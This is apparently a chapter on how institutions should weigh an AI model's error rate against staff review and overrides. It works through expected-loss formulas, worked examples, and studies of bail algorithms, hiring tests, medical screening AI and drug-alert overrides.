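If the model already makes fewer errors than the staff, waiting to use it until its inconsistency is repaired leads to more errors. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month, and its staff make 100 errors where the model would make 50. A repair that takes a month to build would cut the model's errors to 40. Using the unrepaired model during that month prevents 50 errors, and the clinic can still install the repair when it is ready.

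Repairing the inconsistency should come before launch if the model outperforms the staff only after the repair, or if contradictions do more harm than the error rate suggests. They can do so, for example, when insurers can choose the wording or when separate answers must fit together in one treatment plan. A quick repair, such as a better input format, is worth making before launch in any case.

To check that accuracy has not fallen, the institution should run the old and new versions on the same cases with known outcomes, and count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. It should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, because "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, 30 answers get worse and 30 get better. Measured accuracy is unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval for the change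 in accuracy runs from a loss of about 1.5 percentage points to an equal gain. At the same rate of changed answers, ruling out a loss of more than one point would take about 2,300 cases.

The institution should count dangerous errors separately, since a repaired model can make the same total number of errors but miss more emergencies. It should also test the repaired model with wordings and consistency checks that weren't used in the repair, and include pairs of cases that need different answers, to detect a model that answers "Yes" to everything.

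## Calculating whether to use, overrule or review

An institution that knows how often the model and its staff make mistakes can calculate which policy does the least harm. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the average cost of errors plus the cost of staff time spent preventing them. Reviewing flagged cases lowers this loss only if reviewers make fewer errors than the model on those cases and the savings exceed the cost of their time.

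### The expected-loss formula

The calculation uses six numbers:

- f, the share of cases with a flag
- m, the model's error rate on flagged cases
- u, the model's error rate on unflagged cases
- h, the reviewers' error rate on flagged cases
- L, the cost of an error
- c, the cost of a review

If the model decides every case, the expected loss per case is

L × [f·m + (1 − f)·u]

If people decide the flagged cases, their error rate replaces the model's on those cases, and each one also costs a review:

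L × [f·h + (1 − f)·u] + f·c

The unflagged cases contribute the same amount to both, so they drop out of the difference. Review lowers the loss by f × [L(m − h) − c], which is positive only when

m − h > c/L

Reviewing flagged cases is worthwhile only if the model's error rate on them exceeds the reviewers' error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces this approach to C. K. Chow, who showed in 1970 that a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version for reviewers who make mistakes. Those mistakes can change the decision. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty should go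 to a perfect reviewer if a review costs 20% of the loss from a fault, but not if it costs 40%. If the reviewer would get 15% of such cases wrong, a review reduces the chance of error by only 15 percentage points, so even the cheaper review costs more than it saves.

### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose consistency checks flag 100 of 1,000 cases. The model makes 80 errors, 35 of them on flagged cases and 45 on the other 900. People working alone would make 200 errors.

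If reviewers decide the flagged cases and get 30 wrong, the total is 75 errors (30 + 45), five fewer than with no review. If they get 40 wrong, the total is 85, so review does harm even if it is free.

Reviewers who get 30 wrong prevent five errors in 100 reviews, or one error per 20 reviews. Review therefore saves money only if one review costs less than a twentieth of what an error costs. The table assumes that an error costs $1,000 and that a person's decision costs either $30 or $60.

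| Policy | Errors | Human decisions | Total at $30 each | Total at $60 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 80 | 0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Reviewers get 30 flagged cases wrong | 75 | 100 | $78,000 | $81,000 |
| Reviewers get 40 flagged cases wrong | 85 | 100 | $88,000 | $91,000 |
| People decide everything | 200 | 1,000 | $230,000 | $260,000 |

In this example, people are wrong on 20% of all cases, but even the better reviewers are wrong on 30% of the flagged ones. This is plausible, because a case that is hard for the model may also be hard for people. An institution that used the overall 20% in the formula would expect review to prevent 15 errors, when it would prevent only five.

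Letting staff overrule the model on any case reduces errors on yes-or-no questions only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases they overrule, because an override is right exactly when the model was wrong. If staff overrule 60 answers, 25 rightly and 35 wrongly, errors rise from 80 to 90. The model is wrong in only 8% of cases, so staff have to choose very well which answers to overrule.

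Review can also save money overall. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* describes an analysis of Singapore's screening program for diabetic eye disease. Screening cost $77 per patient per year when done by people, $66 when fully automated, and $62 when people checked the images that the AI flagged as abnormal. The automated system's false-alarm rate had the largest effect on the difference, so the human check probably saved more than it cost by preventing needless referrals.

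### When a missed illness costs ten times a false alarm

The rule treats all errors as equally costly. If a missed illness does as much harm as ten false alarms, the institution has to count the two separately. Here is one way that the errors on the 100 flagged cases could divide:

| Who decides | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Errors | Harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 30 | 35 | 80 |
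| Reviewers who get 30 wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 | 120 |
| Reviewers who get 40 wrong | 2 | 38 | 40 | 58 |

The reviewers with the fewest errors now do the most harm, because they miss twice as many illnesses as the model. The more cautious reviewers make five more errors than the model but do less harm. Over 100 reviews, they prevent harm equivalent to 22 false alarms, so using them is worthwhile if the burden of each review is less than 0.22 of the harm from a false alarm.

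The model's two possible answers also need different thresholds for review when one kind of error is worse than the other. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. The paper assumed that missing a warm day is as bad as having to do 100 reviews, and a false alarm as bad as having to do three. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong (1/100), and a prediction of "too warm" only when it has more than a 33% chance (1/3).

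An institution should adjust the model's threshold before it pays for reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the best threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, so the model should call a patient ill whenever the chance of illness exceeds about 9%. In the salmon study, the model's errors cost the equivalent of about 2.6 reviews a day with the ordinary 50% threshold. A threshold based on the costs of each error reduced this to 0.6 without any reviewers. The best review policy reduced it to 0.42, but only with simulated reviewers who never made a mistake.

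Yu and colleagues also tested reviewers who made mistakes. One policy sent 44% of days to a reviewer, because the high cost of a miss made even slightly doubtful days worth checking. The model was already right on about 93% of those days, so reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%. When a missed day cost only as much as five reviews, the same policy cost slightly more than no review, even with perfect reviewers.

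In breast screening, the decision to use AI depends on the weights given to missed cancers and needless callbacks. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study in which AI cleared about two-thirds of mammograms without a radiologist. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the share of women called back for more tests rose by nearly as much. Suppose a program used to call back 1,000 women and find 100 cancers. It would now call back 1,150 and find 115, which is 15 more cancers and 135 more needless callbacks. Even without counting the radiologists' time it saves, the change is worthwhile if a missed cancer does more harm than nine needless callbacks.

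Whether people should be involved at all can also depend on how much a health service will pay for better outcomes. According to *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, radiologists assisted by AI are the best value if the service will pay less than about S$30,000 for an extra year of healthy life. AI alone is better value above roughly S$35,000 to S$40,000, because it finds more cancers.

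### Errors that the model and the reviewer share

Reviewers reduce errors only if they correct more wrong answers than they introduce. For example, if the model gets 35 of 100 flagged cases wrong, reviewers who get 30 wrong might correct 15 of the model's errors and change 10 of its 65 right answers to wrong ones. The remaining 30 errors would then be 20 that the model made and 10 that the reviewers introduced.

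Now suppose that 25 of the model's 35 errors come from mistakes in the patients' records, such as an outdated list of medicines. Reviewers who read the same records will probably make the same errors. In that case, they can correct at most 10. If they still change 10 right answers to wrong ones, the total stays at 80. Reading the records more carefully will not help much, but phoning the patient might.

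People can also become too confident when they and the AI rely on the same information. Suppose a doctor and a model both put a patient's chance of pneumonia at 50%, then read the same note and raise their estimates to 70%. If the doctor treats the model's answer as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate again, to 84%, although she has learned nothing new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect and finds that it helps determine whether the person, the AI or the two together should decide. When their information overlaps little, the AI's advice can help even people who combine it imperfectly with what they know.

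In the 1,000-case example, 45 of the 80 errors are on unflagged cases, which reviewers never see, so even perfect reviewers could not bring the total below 45. Consistency checks can leave many errors unflagged. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 200 medical questions, each asked in five styles. One model, Gemma 2, chose the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of the questions.

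### When waiting does harm

If a patient has to wait for the reviewer, the harm from the delay adds to the cost of the review. With d for the average harm per reviewed case, the rule becomes

m − h > (c + d)/L

In the 1,000-case example, m − h is 0.05. If the average delay does a fiftieth as much harm as an error, review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.03 of an error, instead of 0.05. If the delay does a twentieth as much harm, review is not worthwhile even if it is free. A clinic can sometimes avoid this harm by acting on the safer answer during the review, such as by sending a patient with chest pain to the emergency department while a doctor reads the file.

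Each review also delays the other cases in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) accounts for this by adding a penalty to each minute of a reviewer's time for the extra waiting it causes. The penalty rises steeply when reviewers are busy. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals, a reviewer who can handle ten cases an hour and receives eight will finish a case half an hour after it arrives, on average. If a slightly more sensitive flag raises arrivals to nine an hour, the average time flagged patients wait for a decision doubles to an hour.

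When reviewers can't check every flagged case, they should take those where review has the largest expected gain, which are not always those where the model is least certain. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) found that choosing cases by expected gain led to better decisions than choosing them by the model's uncertainty.

### Measuring the reviewers' error rate

An institution can estimate f, m and u by running the model on past cases with known outcomes. For example, *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used 114,229 mammograms from one site to study how low a risk score should be before the AI rules out a case without a radiologist. The cost of a review comes mostly from wages and the time it takes, and how heavily to weigh an error against that cost is partly a value judgment.

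Each organization has to measure h, the error rate of its own reviewers on its own flagged cases. Published figures come from other reviewers and other cases, and the staff's error rate across all cases may be much lower than h.

A short trial can measure how many errors reviewers correct and how many right answers they change to wrong ones. Staff review flagged cases with known outcomes, under the usual time pressure and with the information they would have in practice, including the model's answer. Lonkar recommends also recording the time per review and the number of unresolved cases. If reviewers would normally speak to the patient, the trial needs live cases, because old files leave out what they would learn from the conversation.

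A trial with 100 flagged cases is usually too small to show whether review helps. If reviewers correct 15 errors and spoil 10 right answers, the net gain is 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 15. With 600 cases and the same proportions, it runs from a gain of 1 point to 9. This result would support review if a review costs less than 1% as much as an error, but would be inconclusive if it costs 3% as much. At five minutes each, 600 reviews take 50 hours.

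A larger trial can be used to predict the results of untried policies. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked about 1,500 Americans to judge whether statements were true, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each one was. When the model was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it. When it gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested the policies on new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. Leaving the confident cases to the model and the rest to people gave the right answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the model alone and 72.3% for people deciding every case with its help.

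Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger 2026 model with web access. The share of statements worth sending to people fell from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9% with Sol, and the gain in accuracy over the model alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Every 100 human decisions therefore prevented about five errors with GPT-4o but only about three with Sol. If people made every decision with Sol's help, they would be right 83.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone.

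These participants were members of the public, and experts might add more. The estimate for Sol also assumes that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. Still, an institution should redo the calculation whenever it changes models, because a review policy that helped with the old model may not help with the new one.

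### Should a model that contradicts itself ever decide?

In the 1,000-case example, refusing to use the model because it contradicts itself raises the number of errors from 80 to 200. Its contradictions do guarantee that some of its decisions are wrong, but experts contradict themselves too, so a rule against self-contradicting decision-makers would also disqualify the staff.

Nobody could confirm that a system met this standard anyway. Arkes and colleagues note that checking n beliefs for consistency in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For 1,000 answers, that is 499,500, and checking pairs misses contradictions that appear only among three or more answers. They also cite an experiment with more than 800 people in which those whose choices violated standard rules of consistency earned more on average than the rest. Those choices were about money, so they are weak evidence about diagnosis,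 but they show that inconsistent decisions can have better results.

Even an institution that considers a machine's error much worse than a person's may have some cases it should leave to the machine. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs and made no errors on roughly 40% of them. If the institution can identify such photographs in advance, it should let the algorithm handle them, however heavily it counts the algorithm's errors.

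The objection is sometimes right. If nobody has measured the model's accuracy, its contradictions may be the best evidence available, and frequent ones are a good reason not to use it. The objection can also be right when someone can choose the wording to get a particular answer, or when several answers must fit together in one plan, as in the earlier examples. A duty to treat like cases alike may also rule out a model, whatever its expected loss.

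### Is average accuracy all that matters?

The opposite view is that the institution should use whichever decision-maker is right most often and ignore the contradictions. This is correct if all errors do similar harm, each decision is independent of the others, nobody can manipulate the wording, and nobody can identify a group of cases in which people outperform the AI by enough to justify their time.

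When someone can identify such a group, choosing by the average misses a chance to reduce errors. In the study by Raghu and colleagues, doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the eye images and the algorithm on 4%, so choosing by the average would mean giving every image to the algorithm. Giving some images to the algorithm and the rest to doctors reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of this improvement came from using the time doctors saved to have several of them look at each remaining image.

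Average accuracy can also improve while dangerous errors increase. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions, after a radiologist had marked as high-risk the wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. A system that searched for evidence in several steps was right 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 76.0% for one that searched once. But it made high-risk errors on 10.3% of questions, compared with 9.6%. Per 1,000 questions, it made 28 fewer minor errors and seven more high-risk ones, so it is the worse choice if a high-risk error does more than four times as much harm as a minor one. The difference in high-risk errors is only one or two of the 200 questions, so another set of questions might reverse it.

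Consistency checks may not find these errors. Wind and colleagues asked the models each question repeatedly, without supplying any evidence, and scored how stable the answers were, with 100% meaning that every answer was the same. The score averaged 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for high-risk wrong ones. The high-risk errors were also concentrated on certain questions. On the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error, so comparing models would often not reveal the problem either.

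Rare catastrophes are the strongest reason not to rely on average accuracy. If a model makes 80 ordinary errors per 1,000 cases and one fatal error per 2,000, and a fatal error counts as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, its expected loss per 1,000 cases is equivalent to 580 ordinary errors (80 + 500). If people make 200 ordinary errors per 1,000 cases but only one fatal error per 20,000, their expected loss is 250 (200 + 50), so they are the better choice despite being less accurate.

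A test on 1,000 cases has a 61% chance of including none of the model's fatal errors. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. It would take about 60,000 cases to show that a rate is below 1 in 20,000. Lonkar therefore recommends setting a separate limit for each critical kind of error before the test, and allowing automatic decisions only if the model is shown to be below every limit, however good its average is.

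If the institution can't run a test that large, it can have a person check every answer that could be fatal if wrong, such as an unusually high dose, whether or not a consistency check has flagged it. If 20 cases in 1,000 need this review and each review costs a twentieth as much as an ordinary error, the 20 reviews together cost as much as one ordinary error. Catching half of the fatal errors would save the cost of 250 ordinary errors.

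## What happens when people may overrule the model

People who may overrule an accurate model improve on it only if they can tell when it is wrong. In a study of bail decisions, about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to overrule, and the rest did better. An institution that allows overrides therefore needs to find out whose overrides help, not just count them.

### Judges and a bail algorithm

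*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. It recommended jail for the riskiest 16% and release for everyone else. Judges saw this recommendation and could overrule it for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended jailing and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing.

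Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a simple count of misconduct would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so usually see more of them misbehave. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them misbehave. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, perhaps only 11 would have misbehaved. A judge who overrules the algorithm only because she wants to release more people would still release them in order of their scores, so her misconduct rate would be the same as the algorithm's. She can do better or worse only by disagreeing with the algorithm about who is risky.

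The selective labels problem arises here too, since the algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge jailed. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of these defendants the judge released, then extended the trend to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant below that score went free, as they would under the algorithm. They repeated the calculation for other scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

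The misconduct rate among people the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, or about 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, with a margin of error of about 28 points.

The overall figures make it plausible that the judges did worse than chance. Of the people they released, 15.9% misbehaved. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. If so, the people they jailed were, on average, lower risk than the people they released. The 14.7% estimate is uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

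The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the objection that they may have been pursuing other goals. Angelova and colleagues also repeated the analysis counting only violent crime, and then weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. In the weighted version, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The result may not apply to other courts. In the Dane County trial described earlier, the judge made fewer errors than the risk score, so removing that judge's discretion because of these findings would have made the court's decisions worse.

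### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts that the algorithm used. They also had about the same experience and political affiliations. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

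The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used private information, meaning information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's release decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so private information was helping them. The other judges did worse than their model, so private information was making their decisions less accurate.

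The worse judges were more likely than the better ones to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race. This evidence is only suggestive, partly because the better group includes every judge whose chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

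Overrides can also bring back the inconsistency that a fixed rule avoids. The worse judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Two people with the same record could get different decisions because of who had appeared in court the day before.

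### Hiring managers who made exceptions

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar problem at 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The companies introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged but did not require managers to use it. Turnover was the companies' main concern, since the median worker left after 99 days. With the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

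Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over one with a higher rating. Suppose ten green applicants and five lower-rated yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. That makes seven exceptions, because the yellow applicant was hired over seven greens. The maximum would be 40, from hiring four yellows over all ten greens, so the manager's exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average rate across the companies was 22%.

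Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location and accounted for the ratings of the applicants they had to choose from. In the companies that measured output per hour, there was no sign that these workers made up for their shorter stays by being more productive. A manager might make an exception because an interview revealed something the test missed, or because of a bias or mistake. If better information were the only reason, managers who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

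The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant turned the job down. The researchers also did not assign discretion at random. Even if the finding is right, some exceptions may have been good decisions, so a company might do better by limiting the number of exceptions than by banning them.

### When people notice that a score is wrong

There is also evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes. In *A case for humans-in-the-loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied workers who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-welfare hotline. According to Lee and colleagues, the workers were less likely to follow the score when it misstated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

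People's ability to notice some errors is a real safeguard against a faulty score, but it does not guarantee that overrides help overall. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 are wrong. If staff reject 40% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, they are twice as likely to reject a wrong recommendation, but they correct 40 errors and introduce 180, so the total rises from 100 to 240. When a model is right 90% of the time, overrides reduce errors only if people are more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 95%, they must be more than 19 times as likely. It therefore becomes harder for people to reduce errors through overrides as models improve, unless they have information that points to the model's particular mistakes.

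Lee and colleagues tested whether arbitrary variation in a model's scores carries over into people's decisions. For each of 19,545 university applications, they showed admissions officers a score from one of their two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. Among these, applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted only 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

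The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so even a one-point effect would have increased an applicant's chances by about a quarter. There was no clear effect among applicants who got a score of 9 or 10 from at least one model, and the effect did not consistently increase as the gap between the two scores grew.

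The arbitrary choice of model therefore had little effect on the officers' decisions. This does not show that the decisions were good, because officers who ignored the scores and tossed coins would have produced the same result. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or used it but disregarded small differences. If they gave it little weight, they were protected from its arbitrary variation but also gained little from any useful information in it. The experiment also could not measure accuracy, because selective admissions have no agreed right answer.

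How an institution presents a model's output may affect how much people rely on it. The university presented its score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and never recommended admission or rejection. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a release that the algorithm supported is easier to defend. The two settings differ in many other ways, so an institution should test both forms of presentation on its own staff.

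### Experiments that combine people and AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues compared performance using Hedges' g, which divides the difference in averages by the standard deviation so that results from different tasks are comparable.

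| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

When the AI was more accurate than people, letting people overrule it usually made decisions worse than the AI's own. But people using the AI still made better decisions than people working without it. If the law requires a person to make the final decision, an institution can still gain from the model, though less than if it used the model's answers unchanged.

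In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the two together 69%. On another task in the same experiment, classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

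The results varied widely between experiments, all of which were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical study gave people little chance to learn, with one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

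Berger and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did somewhat better, relative to the better of the two alone, in studies where people received this feedback (g of 0.12) than in studies where they didn't (−0.17). The difference was largest when the AI also explained its answers. In those studies, g was 0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This may be because people can learn from feedback which explanations to trust.

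This evidence is promising but weak. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, and the estimates with feedback are uncertain enough to include no benefit. Feedback is also harder to provide in practice. An experimenter can reveal the right answer within seconds, whereas a clinic may wait months to learn whether a patient it sent home had cancer.

The best-known medical example, now mainly of historical interest, is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 physicians up to six difficult cases and let half of the physicians consult GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

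The physicians had to question the chatbot themselves, and a third of them had used it at most once, whereas the researchers had carefully written the prompt for the model working alone. Some physicians may never have seen the answer that scored so well, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they rejected good advice. In the experiment on true and false statements described in the previous section, everyone saw GPT-4o's estimate, yet people were still slightly less accurate than the model alone.

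### Why the override rate is a poor measure

For decades, hospital prescribing software has warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations and allergies, and doctors have been able to override the warnings. Ye and Bronstein (2025), in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, report that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system. Doctors may be routinely ignoring good advice, or the software may be giving a lot of bad advice.

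Suppose two hospitals have the same override rate of 90%, each overriding 900 of 1,000 alerts. In the first, only 50 alerts were worth acting on, and the doctors accepted all of them along with 50 false alarms, so every override was right. In the second, 300 alerts were worth acting on and the doctors accepted only 100 of them, so 200 overrides exposed patients to avoidable risk.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, looked for a way to tell false alerts from valid ones. At a large hospital in Alabama, doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Fewer than 10% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had already received the prescribed drug after the hospital recorded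 the allergy. Many of these patients could probably tolerate the drug, so many of the overrides were probably right.

But the prescribers also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same rate as for milder ones. They may have done so out of habit. Some patients may also have received the drug again only because someone had dismissed an earlier alert without reading it. Masud and colleagues cite research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug. Someone has to check what each patient could safely take to find out which overrides were inappropriate.

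An institution can learn more from the override rate if it knows how accurate the model is. If a model is wrong on 80 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and staff overrule it on 200, at least 120 of those overrides must be wrong. A low rate doesn't guarantee that the overrides are right, since staff who overrule the model only 50 times could be wrong every time.

### Rules for an override policy

Anyone who overrules the model should have to state the private information behind the decision, such as "the caller was too breathless to finish a sentence". "Clinical judgment" is not enough, because nobody can check later whether it was a good reason. The form should not have a default answer. At the Alabama hospital, physicians told the researchers that they often chose a meaningless reason, such as the one already selected, to get past an alert.

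A different answer on a second run is a reason to look at the case again, but it does not justify an override by itself, because the model's own inconsistency is not private information in this sense. Staff could also override the model without anyone seeing it, by rerunning it until it agreed with them. The log should therefore include every query and answer, the person's decision and stated reason, and eventually the outcome.

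The institution can then score each person's overrides. In this invented example, three nurses have each handled 2,000 yes-or-no cases with a model that is right 92% of the time:

| Nurse | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Change in errors | Share right, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 65 | 35 | 30 fewer | 65% (55% to 74%) |
| B | 100 | 35 | 65 | 30 more | 35% (26% to 45%) |
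| C | 20 | 12 | 8 | 4 fewer | 60% (36% to 81%) |

Nurses A and B overrule the model equally often, but A's overrides reduce errors and B's increase them. B is right in 35% of her overrides, compared with the 8% expected if she overruled answers at random, but overrides reduce errors only when more than half are right. If missing an emergency is much worse than an unnecessary visit, the institution should add up the harm that each override prevented or caused. It may find that a cautious nurse prevents more harm than she causes, even though most of her overrides are wrong.

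Nurse C has too few overrides for a firm conclusion. Angelova and colleagues had the same problem with most individual judges, so they reported the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm instead of naming them. They found that skill persists. When a judge's record in the first half of the study predicted a misconduct rate one point higher than the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the second half was on average 0.69 points higher. Before making that prediction, they moved each judge's estimate toward the group's average, and they moved it further when the judge's record was noisier. An institution should do the same, because in any large group a few people will have good or bad records by luck.

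Someone also has to decide whether each override was right. Sometimes the outcome shows this, as when a patient whom the model would have sent home turns out to have had a heart attack. When it does not, experts can judge a random sample of disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model. When the decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome, as jailing a defendant does, the institution needs to compare the model's decisions with people's at equal release rates, as the bail study did.

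Nurse A should keep her discretion, and could review cases for colleagues. Nurse B might need a second person's agreement before overruling the model, or might overrule it only for reasons that have proved reliable. The institution should continue to record what B would have decided, so that she can regain her discretion if her judgment improves. It should also show all three nurses how their overrides turned out. It should not penalize overrides as such, because that would give staff a reason to accept answers they know are wrong. Anyone should be able to stop an action that threatens immediate, serious harm, and explain why afterwards.

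These decisions need regular review, because people change how they use a model as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance addressed this. Wang and Baiocchi recommend a trial in which some staff always have the model, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times.

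Suppose staff who have never used the model are right on 80% of cases, those using it for the first time on 86%, and those who have used it for months on 83%. The lasting benefit is three percentage points, half of what a short trial would have found. If staff who lose access after months of use are right on only 76%, they have become worse at deciding alone, and the institution should not rely on them to catch the model's mistakes.

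The institution can also use the log to improve the model. If many successful overrides cite the same kind of fact, such as breathlessness on the phone, the institution should add a field for it and test whether the model becomes more accurate. In the bail study, judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, so much of the information that the algorithm lacked was already written down.

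## Choosing which cases people should review

The benefit of case-by-case review depends on how well the institution chooses the cases. Consistency checks flag cases where the model is unusually likely to be wrong, but they miss any error that the model repeats in every version of a case. The institution therefore also has to check a random sample of the unflagged cases.

### From disagreement to a flag

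The procedure has five steps:

1. Write several equivalent versions of the case, or plan several runs of one version, using the consistency checks described earlier.
2. Get the model's answer to each in a separate session.
3. Group the answers that would lead to the same action.
4. Calculate the share of answers outside the largest group.
5. Flag the case if that share is above a threshold. Otherwise, use the most common answer.

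If an AI reads five versions of a patient's note about dizziness and answers "emergency" three times and "appointment" twice, the disagreement is 40%. A rule that flags disagreement above 20% would send this patient's case to a person, but not one where the answers split four to one.

The number of versions matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the model gives one of two answers to a case, and each version of the case independently has a 10% chance of getting the less common one. A rule that flags any disagreement will flag this case 27% of the time with three versions, 41% with five and 65% with ten, even though the model is equally reliable each time.

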